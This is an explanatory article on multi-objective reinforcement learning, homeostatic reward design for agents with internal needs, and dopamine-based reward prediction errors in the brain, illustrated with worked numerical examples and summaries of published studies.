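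The scheduler that scored each day separately mostly kept people at the tasks that matched their skill. The ESR scheduler rotated them, which kept all three near the monthly limit but sometimes broke the daily one. The SER scheduler protected the two most skilled employees and let the third exceed the monthly limit. A fourth scheduler, which multiplied the three utilities together, gave the least skilled employee the most toxic task even more often. Each scheduler used a different learning algorithm and ran only three times, so some of these differences may come from the algorithms. The utility function also contributed to the third employee's treatment because it added up the three employees' scores, so two good outcomes could make up for a bad one.

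### Thresholds, priorities and limits

Thresholded lexicographic ordering adds targets to a strict order of priority. The user ranks the objectives and sets a target τᵢ for each except the last. Scores Gᵢ at or above the target count as equal, so the agent compares min(Gᵢ, τᵢ) instead of Gᵢ.

If the kitchen comes first with a target of 4, plans A and C both meet the target, and the robot chooses C because it scores higher in the living room. If the target is 5, C falls short and the robot chooses A. A user can also set the target relative to the best possible result. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with a request to be at most 20% slower than the fastest route. They call this relative allowance slack.

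Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for the strict version, in which more of a higher-ranked objective is always better. In each state, their Q-learning agent starts with all the available actions. It keeps those whose forecast on the first objective is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then filters the survivors on the second objective, and so on. The update for each objective takes its maximum only over the actions that survived the higher-ranked ones:

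Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − η)Qᵢ(s, a) + η[rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′), over surviving actions a′]

With the kitchen first and a small tolerance, the robot chooses A. If the tolerance is instead 6 for the kitchen but still small for the living room, C passes the first filter and wins on the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that the agent learns the right policy in finite environments if it keeps trying every action and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. A designer usually can't know that difference in advance. But for any tolerance τ, the agent eventually loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first objective. This limit is 1 when τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

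Constrained learning maximizes one objective while keeping the others above set limits. Suppose the owners want the cleanest possible kitchen and a score of at least 4 in the living room. The standard method adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price on falling short of the limit. The robot maximizes

kitchen + λ(living room − 4)

while a second update adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(4 − living room))

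Plan A scores 10 − 4λ, B scores 6λ, and C scores 4. When λ is below 1, the robot prefers A, which falls short in the living room, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, the robot prefers B, which exceeds the limit, so λ falls. On average, λ holds steady when the robot follows A 60% of the time and B 40%, which gives an average return of (6, 4).

This meets the limit on average and leaves the kitchen cleaner than C would. But C never scores highest, because either A or B scores at least 6 at every weight. The Lagrangian method is a weighted sum in which the algorithm adjusts the weight, so it suits owners who judge averages. Owners who want the living room cleaned every day would be disappointed 60% of the time.

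### Why non-linear rules are hard to learn

An agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its rewards can ignore those it has already received, because they add the same amount to every option, but an agent that maximizes its worst score has to take them into account. A robot that has earned 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the living room should go to the living room next, while one with the opposite record should go to the kitchen. With non-linear rules like this one, the agent's state has to include the rewards so far. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) point out that it also has to include the time elapsed, because discounting changes how much future rewards add to past ones. Both additions increase the number of situations the agent has to learn about.

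Even with this memory, averaging can mislead the agent. Suppose one door leads to a choice between plans A and B, and another door leads to C. Under the worst-room rule, A and B both score 0, so an agent choosing between them picks at random. Its forecasts for the first door then average (5, 5), which has a worst score of 5. The agent goes through that door instead of taking C, and ends up with a worst score of 0.

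Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference. They tested a simple version with random rewards and two actions. One action was worth 9 in every episode, but its average reward vector was worth only 5. The other was always worth 7. They ran 100 trials for each combination of settings. In all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, the agent ended up choosing the worse action. A linear rule avoids the problem, because if two reward vectors have the same weighted sum, any average of them has that sum too.

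Small errors in the forecasts can also lead to much worse choices. With a kitchen target of 4, an agent that estimates C's kitchen score at 3.9 will choose A and leave the living room uncleaned. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error can only make the agent choose an action that is nearly as good as the best one.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies both kinds of failure in a task with only two decisions. A trader flies to another planet and back, and has to minimize travel time while succeeding on at least 88% of trips. The best policy takes the direct route out, which succeeds 90% of the time, and the slow, safe route home, with an average travel time of 14.5 units.

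Standard multi-objective Q-learning found this policy in only one of 20 runs. Most often it flew out slowly and came back directly, which takes 19.9. Once the trader has reached the second planet, a direct return has a 90% chance of success, which meets the target, so the agent always takes it. Its forecasts there leave out the trips that failed on the way out. Ding and colleagues tried several remedies:

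| Version | Runs that found the best policy |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 of 20 |
| Learning rate reduced over time | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty of −1 for failed trips | 10 of 20 |
| Penalty and reduced learning rate | 20 of 20 |
| Penalty, with an extra stop on the direct route | 0 of 20 |
| Statistics on episodes that miss the current state | 15 of 20 |

Reducing the learning rate removed the noise, but doing only that made the agent settle on the wrong policy every time. Adding the penalty as well solved the problem. But the penalty stopped working when Ding and colleagues changed the map slightly, so a designer can't rely on it in a new environment.

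Tercan and Prabhu found a similar weakness in a maze where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The agent earns reward for the first objective only at the goal, so discounting keeps the forecast of that reward below the target until the last step, and the agent never considers the tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the target, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

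Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its target, and changes the direction of each update to avoid harming objectives that have already met theirs. In this kind of maze, four of ten runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, seven of ten did. This improves on a method that fails completely, but is still unreliable for such small mazes.

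### Changing the weights after training

A commuter may care most about time on one day and about cost on another. Several methods prepare the agent for many sets of weights in advance, so that it does not have to be retrained each time the priorities change.

One option is to store a collection of policies. *C-MORL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first trains a few policies with different fixed weights, then looks for gaps between the resulting trade-offs. Starting from policies near a gap, it improves one objective at a time while keeping the others above a set fraction of their previous level. When a user supplies new weights, the system picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, without further training. However, no set of weights would select plan C, even if the collection contained it.

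C-MORL had the largest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks, by up to 35%, and the highest average utility on nine. Starting with more policies didn't always help. On a simulated hopping robot, six starting policies did better than 11 with the same total amount of training, because each of the 11 got less of it.

Other methods train one policy that takes the weights as an input. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Friedman and Fontaine, 2018), an agent moved a particle to a target while trading off time against fuel. After each step, the algorithm stored extra copies of the experience with other weights and the rewards those weights would have given, so one trip could teach the agent about several priorities. After training, the agent changed its behaviour immediately when given new weights, though it didn't behave optimally. To save fuel,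 it accelerated gently all the way, when it should have accelerated hard and then coasted.

Successor features separate what a policy does from how much anyone values it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features φ, such as dirt removed from each room, so that r = w · φ. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

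The forecast of return for any weights w is then w · ψ(s, a). If the owners change the kitchen's weight from 0.9 to 0.1, the value of plan A drops from 9 to 1 and that of plan B rises from 1 to 9, so the robot can switch plans without relearning. But the agent can only re-evaluate policies it already has. If a compromise worth (6, 6) exists and the agent has never learned it, then at equal weights the agent gets 5 from either A or B instead of 6.

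Mertens and colleagues explain that this framework is equivalent to multi-objective learning with a linear utility. A designer can handle a non-linear effect within a single step, such as the harm from a hard impact, by adding it as another feature, but the method generally can't apply a non-linear rule to the totals across steps. With one feature for every state, the weights can represent any reward that depends only on the state, though a large environment would need an enormous number of features.

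A related method learns a general representation of the environment that can serve many rewards. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained this way for 1.5 million steps scored better on most tasks than competing methods did after 3 million.

### The cost of more objectives

Vamplew and colleagues wrote in their overview of the field that most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives and that most studies use two to four. A system based on a psychological theory of ten basic human values would need ten objectives.

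In principle, extra objectives need not require much more data. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, studied how many samples an agent needs to have a near-optimal policy ready for every possible weighted sum. Compared with a single reward, the number grows by a factor of about

min(number of states, 1 + ln m)

where m is the number of objectives. Going from one objective to 20 therefore multiplies the data by only about four. The agent mainly has to learn how its actions change the world, and this knowledge is the same for every objective. Earlier guarantees for the same setting grew in proportion to m. Wang assumes that the agent already knows the reward functions and can sample any action in any state from a simulator, and counts only the data, not the computation.

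Actual algorithms can be much less efficient. Tests in *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggest that the data its algorithm needs grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of objectives, so doubling the objectives requires about 16 times as much data. The running time of C-MORL grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested it on a building-heating task with nine objectives, where three of the five competing methods exceeded a 100-hour time limit. C-MORL's hypervolume was 9% higher than that of the best competing method that finished, but its average utility was only about 1% higher. These figures are consistent because, in nine dimensions, a 1% improvement on every objective increases the volume by about 9%.

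Other results on increasing the number of rewards are more encouraging. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a policy that takes weights as input performed about as well when the number of objectives quadrupled, in tests with up to 20 objectives. However, each objective depended on a different product and rose steadily with that product's output, so the trade-offs were unusually simple. Skalse and colleagues also found that their lexicographic agents' learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, in random environments with 256 or 512 states.

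### Where a single reward does as well

If the designers know the weights before training and never change them, they can add up the weighted rewards and use an ordinary algorithm. This gives the same best policy without the extra forecasts. They can also use a single reward when the utility function applies to each step separately, even if the function is non-linear.

If the agent remembers its rewards so far, a single reward can also represent a non-linear rule that judges each episode separately, but not one that judges long-run averages. Mertens and colleagues cite a general construction by Cai and colleagues (2023) for rules that judge each episode separately. A cleaning robot trained this way under the worst-room rule would learn to prefer C to the coin toss.

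Keeping the rewards separate doesn't necessarily reduce performance. Skalse and colleagues had agents balance a pole on a cart, with a penalty for leaving a safe area. Their lexicographic Q-learner earned about as much reward as each of two standard scalar agents and learned to stay fairly safe. On a grid with hazardous squares, the same algorithm was the safest of those tested but earned no reward.

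## How do agents with internal needs turn them into reward?

A designer decides what a clean kitchen is worth to a cleaning robot. No one does this for an animal, which values a meal highly when hungry and not at all when full. Homeostatic reinforcement learning imitates this by giving the agent internal variables, such as energy and water, and basing the reward for an action on how the action changes them.

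### Drive reduction

The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that a bodily need, such as a shortage of food, creates a drive, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. According to *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), this theory of drive reduction dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. But it had trouble explaining why animals often eat and drink before they are short of anything, and why people work for money, which does not reduce any bodily need by itself. It also had trouble explaining why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it relieves the same shortage as food taken by mouth.

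The first two problems arise because Hull's theory had no good account of how animals forecast. Reinforcement learning has one, the value function, and George Konidaris and Andrew Barto combined it with Hull's theory in 2006. According to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), each drive in their model had a level between 0 (completely unsatisfied) and 1 (fully satisfied), and the reward was a weighted sum of these levels. The weights changed over time and gave priority to resources that were hard to reach.

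### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin proposed a version without separate weights in 2011 and developed it in their 2014 paper. The agent's internal state h is a list of N variables, each with its own set point h*. The drive measures how far the whole list is from the set points:

D(h) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If n and m are both 2, this is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

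rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Suppose an agent is 6 units short of food and 8 units short of water. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. If it eats 6 units, only the shortage of water remains, so the drive falls to 8 and the agent earns 2. If it then eats 6 more, it has 6 units too much food, the drive goes back up to 10, and the reward is −2. The reward for the same meal also depends on the other need:

| Short of food by | Short of water by | Reward for eating 6 |
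|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 4.4 |

Thirst lowers the value of the meal from 6 to 2, and greater hunger raises it from 2 to 4.4. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals. For example, hungrier rats work harder for food, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

These effects depend on the exponents. If the drive is the squared distance (n = 2, m = 1), the agent's reward for the meal is 36 whether or not it is thirsty, because the shortage of water adds 64 to the drive both before and after the meal. Keramati and Gutkin get the effects of both hunger and thirst by choosing n > m > 1.

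Their choice also makes the agent cautious. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent with one need has a drive of 4 when it is 2 units short. A coin flip between being 0 and 4 units short gives an average drive of 8, so the agent prefers the certain 2-unit shortage. This doesn't contradict the proof that a Markov reward can't express caution about the total return, because this caution concerns the internal state, which the agent can observe.

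### Why the agent stays near its set points

An agent that collects rewards for reducing its drive might seem to have a reason to get hungry first. Discounting prevents this. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

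G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing the return is the same as minimizing the discounted total of future drive. If a designer instead penalized the agent after each step by an amount equal to its current drive, the best policy would be the same.

In the example, the agent can eat 6 and then drink 8, or drink first. Eating first takes the drive from 10 to 8 to 0, which with γ = 0.9 gives a return of 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2. Drinking first takes the drive from 10 to 6 to 0 and gives 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, so the agent deals with the larger shortage first. Without discounting, both orders would give 10. So would a plan in which the agent nearly starved on the way, because later falls in drive would cancel out every rise.

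Minimizing future drive sometimes means accepting more of it now. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps clear an infection. The same reasoning explains behaviour that anticipates a need. In one experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the rats received the cue without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that could start warming up at the cue or do nothing.

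They also tested whether an agent must nearly die to learn that extreme states are bad. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point with no knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each step. None got more than 61 units away in 1,500 steps. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely at first, and each wrong step makes the agent less likely to repeat it. This protection depends on the steps being small and reversible, so it would not help an agent that could fall off a cliff.

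### When the reward relies on an estimate

To explain the injected food, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates reward from taste and smell, which predict what food will do to the body. The reward is then the drop in drive that the agent expects from the food, and it comes before digestion. Dopamine neurons also respond immediately to unexpected food.

An older experiment with thirsty animals fits this account. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water by mouth learned to use the yellow key. But in further tests, the animals stopped seeking water once they had received enough in total, by whichever route. The model reproduces both results because the agent's reward depends on the water it tastes,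 while its thirst depends on the water it receives.

The proof that reward-seeking keeps the agent healthy assumes that these estimates are right on average. Saccharin has no calories, but an agent that overestimates its effect on hunger will still seek it. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward for each meal. With one need and a squared drive, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. A bonus of 8 is equivalent to raising it by 2 units for meals of 2 units, or by 4 units for meals of 1 unit. The agent therefore overeats, even though its true set point hasn't changed.

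### Many needs, one number

A homeostatic agent can have any number of internal variables, but its reward is still a single number. That reward is Markov as long as the agent's state includes them. Homeostatic learning is therefore one way of choosing a scalar reward, and the limits on what scalar rewards can express still apply.

A homeostatic agent stops eating when it is full, whereas an agent that always gets 1 point for a meal could stand next to the food and eat forever. The homeostatic agent's priorities also change with its needs, so nobody has to supply new weights when it gets thirsty, as the commuter did. The agent that was 8 short of water drank first, and it would have eaten first if the numbers had been reversed.

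The single number still discards information. A reward of 2 could mean the agent ate 6 units of food or drank about 2.7 units of water. Like the cup robot that stored only its totals, the agent has to be trained again if water is given more weight.

The drive formula also determines which shortages count as equally bad. An agent that is 10 short of water and not hungry has a drive of 10, the same as the agent that was 6 short of food and 8 short of water. If a shortage of 10 is fatal, the two states shouldn't have the same drive. Setting both exponents to 4 lowers the drive to about 8.6 for the agent short of both and leaves it at 10 for the agent short only of water, so the larger shortage counts for more. But no choice of exponents gives one need strict priority over another, just as no fixed weight gave safety strict priority for the cup robot.

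### Agents with simulated bodies

Laurencon and colleagues noticed that in the original theory, the internal state changed only when the agent acted, so an agent that reached its set points could stay idle from then on. In their model, the internal variables change continuously, even when the agent is idle. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) put such an agent in a closed square with two resources. The agent could walk, run, consume a resource or rest, and it was subject to both muscle fatigue and lack of sleep.

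Ordinary Q-learning works badly when time steps are very short, so the agent instead learned to estimate its total future drive. It chose the action that minimized its current drive plus the rate at which this total was changing. It learned to regulate both resources, though in a very simple world.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) simulated a more demanding body, a four-legged robot with eight joints. Its enclosure contained ten red and ten blue food balls, each of which supplied 0.1 units of one of two nutrients, depending on its colour. The robot's level of each nutrient fell by 0.00015 units every 0.05 seconds, so it needed a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds. It died if either level was more than 1 unit from its set point. The reward was 100 times the decrease in the squared distance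 between the nutrient levels and their set points, minus small penalties for tilting and using force. The robot learned to walk and find food without any direct reward for doing either.

Yoshida and colleagues then tested how the robot compromised when it could not get the right balance of nutrients. Suppose it needs 10 units of each nutrient, but the only food contains three parts red to one part blue. Biologists have described three patterns in animals, which would give these results:

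| Pattern | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near as possible to the target | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: exceed one target by as much as you miss the other | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: meet the blue target and ignore red | 30 | 10 |

Robots with three different kinds of metabolism were trained with the same reward function. When the body handled the nutrients separately, the robot roughly followed the closest-distance pattern. When a surplus of one nutrient could replace a shortage of the other, it followed the equal-distance pattern. When the body discarded any extra red nutrient and never ran short of it, the robot ignored red. The tests covered foods from 20% to 80% red, with 20 sessions for each mixture, but the averages include only sessions in which the robot survived.

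The closest-distance robots ate more than the theory predicted when the food was mostly red. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the robots kept going to blue balls when they were short of blue, as they had learned to do in training, even though balls of both colours now had the same contents. The reward still measured the robots' real needs, but what they had learned about colour no longer helped them meet those needs.

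In another experiment, they kept the first metabolism but gave the two nutrients different weights in the drive. As blue's weight rose from 1 to 16 times red's, the robots' behaviour shifted from the closest-distance pattern towards no interaction. In the example, an ideal agent with a 16-to-1 weighting would eat 22.8 units of red and 7.6 of blue. The robots' priorities changed from moment to moment with their internal needs, but the designers' weights determined the compromise the robots reached over time.

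### Making one agent's need part of another's

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studied whether a homeostatic agent would help another one. In the simplest game, only one of two agents has access to food, and at each step it can eat the food or pass it to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent gets food. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. The game ends early if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

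There were four versions of the agent with the food. One knew only its own energy level and tried to keep it high. Another could also see its partner's level. A third couldn't see the partner's level, but half of the partner's drive counted as its own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth version had both the information and the shared drive. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. Only the two with the shared drive learned to keep both agents alive. Of those two, the version that couldn't see its partner's level passed food very often, while the version that could see it was more selective.

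The basic result follows almost directly from the reward. An agent that cares only about its own energy always does best by eating, so information about its partner gives it no reason to share. With the shared drive, feeding a hungry partner reduces the total by about 1.5. Helping also carries a 10% risk of raising the agent's own drive by 2.9, an average increase of about 0.3, so it is worthwhile whenever the agent's own energy is high. The reward is still one number, and the designers chose how much the partner's needs would count.

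It was less obvious that agents could learn to help when they had to work out their partner's state. In a further experiment, each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy level. The agent with the food learned to read its own expressions, then used the same method to estimate its partner's energy. It also had to carry food along a corridor to reach the partner. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average, with ranges where Yoshida and Man tested two ways of presenting the expression:

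| Agent with the food | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes its partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Only shares its partner's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never gets food lasts about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed their partners gave almost no help. Agents with a shared drive did better if they could read expressions accurately, but even those with an untrained reader helped somewhat, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain. The method also depends on both agents expressing a given energy level in the same way. An agent with a different kind of body might misread its partner and respond to needs the partner does not have.

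### One learner for each need

All these agents combine their needs into one reward before learning. The alternative is to give each need its own learner and combine the learners' forecasts when the agent acts. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent could see only the squares around it. Its four internal variables started at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell by 0.004 at each step. The agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

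The single learner's reward was the fall in a combined drive. In the other design, four learners each received a reward based on one variable. The agent added the four learners' forecasts for each action and usually took the action with the highest sum.

Both agents initially took some random actions to explore. The single learner did better when this random phase lasted longer, up to 10,000 steps. The agent with four learners needed almost no random phase to do as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues think the needs themselves make the agent explore. When thirst determines where the agent goes, the learner responsible for food also finds out what is there.

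Halfway through some runs, one internal variable was fixed at 20, far above its set point and outside the range the agents had experienced. The agent with one learner then had trouble regulating the other three variables and didn't clearly recover, while the agent with four learners was largely unaffected. Before the change, the agent with four learners had also reached stable levels sooner.

Much of this comparison was fair. Both designs had 1.09 million adjustable parameters and the same inputs, learning rate and discount factor. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for the single learner, which should have favoured that design.

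But the rewards were different. The combined drive used exponents of n = 4 and m = 2, so with dᵢ as the distance of variable i from its set point, it was

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

With the same exponents, the drive for each separate learner was dᵢ². These drives don't add up to the combined drive, and the difference matters a lot when one variable is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its set point. Suppose another variable is 2 units off and the remaining two are at their set points. Correcting the 2 units earns the separate learner a reward of 4. The single learner would also earn 4 if the stuck variable were at its set point, but with that variable at 20 it earns only √(50,625 + 16) − √50,625, or about 0.04.

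In the robustness test, the single learner therefore got almost no reward for looking after its other needs. Its poor performance may be partly due to the drive formula rather than to having one learner. A single learner rewarded for reducing the sum of the squared distances would be a better comparison, because its reward would equal the sum of the four separate rewards.

The researchers extended this work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). In simulations of several environments, agents with separate learners again explored without outside help and coped better with change. They also maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two advantages to better exploration and to more efficient representations in the separate learners.

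Using separate learners may well make learning easier, but adding their forecasts with equal weights still produces a weighted sum, so this design doesn't let the agent pursue new kinds of goals.

### Curiosity and other internal rewards

Agents can also generate rewards unrelated to bodily needs. Designers often give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for experiences it failed to predict, so that it explores even when the task offers no reward. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts these bonuses with rewards based on an agent's internal condition, which continue to guide behaviour when there is nothing new to discover. The two can work together, since a curious agent may find water before it is thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards for novelty, because no known bodily variable regulates them.

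Curiosity may involve more than one signal. Gruaz's research suggests that novelty and information gain are two main dimensions of curious behaviour. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues note that artificial agents respond differently to randomness depending on whether they seek novelty, surprise or information. A television showing random noise is always surprising, so an agent that seeks surprise can keep watching it, while one that seeks information has nothing to learn from it. In most systems, the designer multiplies the curiosity bonus by a weight and adds it to the task's reward, so the agent again learns from one number.

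## Does the brain learn from one reward signal or many?

A simulated agent can combine its needs into one reward before it learns, or use a separate learner for each need. Neuroscientists have found signs of both designs in animals, mostly by recording from dopamine neurons. These cells lie in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical that changes the strength of connections between other neurons. Much of it goes to the striatum, a region that helps animals choose actions.

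### Dopamine as a prediction error

When an animal gets an unexpected drop of juice, 75–80% of its dopamine neurons fire in a brief burst (Schultz, 2013, *Updating dopamine reward signals*). The burst starts within a tenth of a second and reflects the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted. Firing rises if the reward is better than predicted, falls if it is worse, and stays the same if it is as predicted. Once the animal has learned that a light predicts juice, the light triggers the burst and the juice no longer does.

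The rule for updating a value function contains the same quantity, in brackets:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error was 1.5 for the cup robot at the hallway door. In a multi-step task, monkeys' dopamine responses closely matched the errors this formula gives.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) supports the formula with experiments that stimulated the striatal neurons driving dopamine neurons. If these striatal neurons represent V, constant stimulation keeps V the same from one moment to the next, and with no reward the formula gives −(1 − γ)V. Dopamine activity did settle below baseline, and more frequent stimulation lowered it further.

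### A common currency

A hungry and thirsty animal can't compare grams of food with millilitres of water until it puts them on one scale. Researchers call this scale a common currency, and dopamine responses have many of the properties it would need. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), the responses don't distinguish a likely small reward from an unlikely large one if both have the same expected value. In research that Schultz reviewed, dopamine responses shrank as rewards were delayed, and so did the value monkeys placed on those rewards. Compared with a reward 2 seconds away, the monkeys valued one 4 seconds away about 25% less, one 8 seconds away about 50% less and one 16 seconds away about 75% less.

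Dopamine neurons signal the value of a reward on a subjective scale. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), two monkeys received up to 12 different amounts of liquid at unpredictable times. The responses of 37 neurons followed each monkey's utility curve, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys bid for rewards, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the same amount on trials when the animals bid more.

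Dopamine neurons may be where the brain combines the features of a reward. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012) describes recordings from rodents in which these neurons combined the size and delay of a reward, while single neurons in the ventral striatum generally did not. Most of these experiments used only one kind of reward, so although they show that the brain combines amount, probability and delay into one value, they don't show that it learns about food and water from the same scalar signal.

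### Many numbers for one reward

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) reports that later work has complicated the classical account without overturning it. Researchers have used differences among dopamine neurons to support three claims: that the brain uses many numbers to describe a single reward, that it divides the error for a single reward among the sights and sounds that could have predicted it, and that it tracks food, water and other rewards separately. Only the third claim describes a vector reward.

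Using many numbers for one reward is called distributional coding. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed it as an alternative to the standard theory, in which the brain stores only the average expected reward. Suppose a cue predicts either nothing or 10 drops of juice, with equal chances. If a forecast moves three times as far after a good surprise as after an equally large bad one, it settles at 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5. Forecasts with other biases settle elsewhere:

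| The forecast responds more to | Sure reward of 5 | Equal chance of 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Good surprises, by three to one | 5 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Bad surprises, by three to one | 5 | 2.5 |

Together, the three forecasts distinguish the gamble from the sure reward, although both have the same average. Dabney and colleagues found strong support for the theory in recordings from single neurons in the midbrain of mice. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that some neurons learn faster from good surprises and others from bad ones, a systematic variation that a code for the average alone would not produce.

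*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found the same kind of coding in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, recorded from the striatum of mice. They identified a circuit that tracks how much rewards vary, according to AZoLifeSciences' *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025). Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to time in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. The map's dimensions are a reward's size and timing, so it still describes one kind of reward.

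All this evidence concerns how an animal forecasts reward. Distributional forecasts can help the animal avoid risk, but it could learn them all from a single scalar reward.

### One error divided among many inputs

In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) trained mice to turn a wheel when a striped pattern appeared on their left or right. Before the mice had received any reward, dopamine fibres in one part of the striatum already responded to patterns on the opposite side of the body. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side. When the researchers stimulated the fibres as those patterns appeared, the mice performed better on that side.

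The results fit a model in which each dopamine neuron calculates its error from only some of the available information. One neuron might use mainly what the animal sees on its left and another what it sees on its right, though both would be learning about the same drops of sugar water.

Oemisch, Westendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits*, recorded 1,960 units in the frontal cortex and striatum of two monkeys. The monkeys chose between two moving patterns, and only the colour determined whether they got juice. About 53% of the neurons tested signalled errors that depended on a feature of the chosen pattern. One neuron, for example, responded to surprising results after the monkey chose one colour but not the other. These signals emerged about a tenth of a second later than general error signals. The study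 is evidence about how the brain assigns credit for a reward, since juice was the only reward and the signals did not come from dopamine neurons.

### Errors about what arrived

Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. Switching the flavour without changing the amount made dopamine neurons fire more, until the rats got used to the new flavour. In rats with damage to the hippocampus, the neurons did not respond to the switch. In rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, firing stayed high throughout, as if each drop were unexpected.

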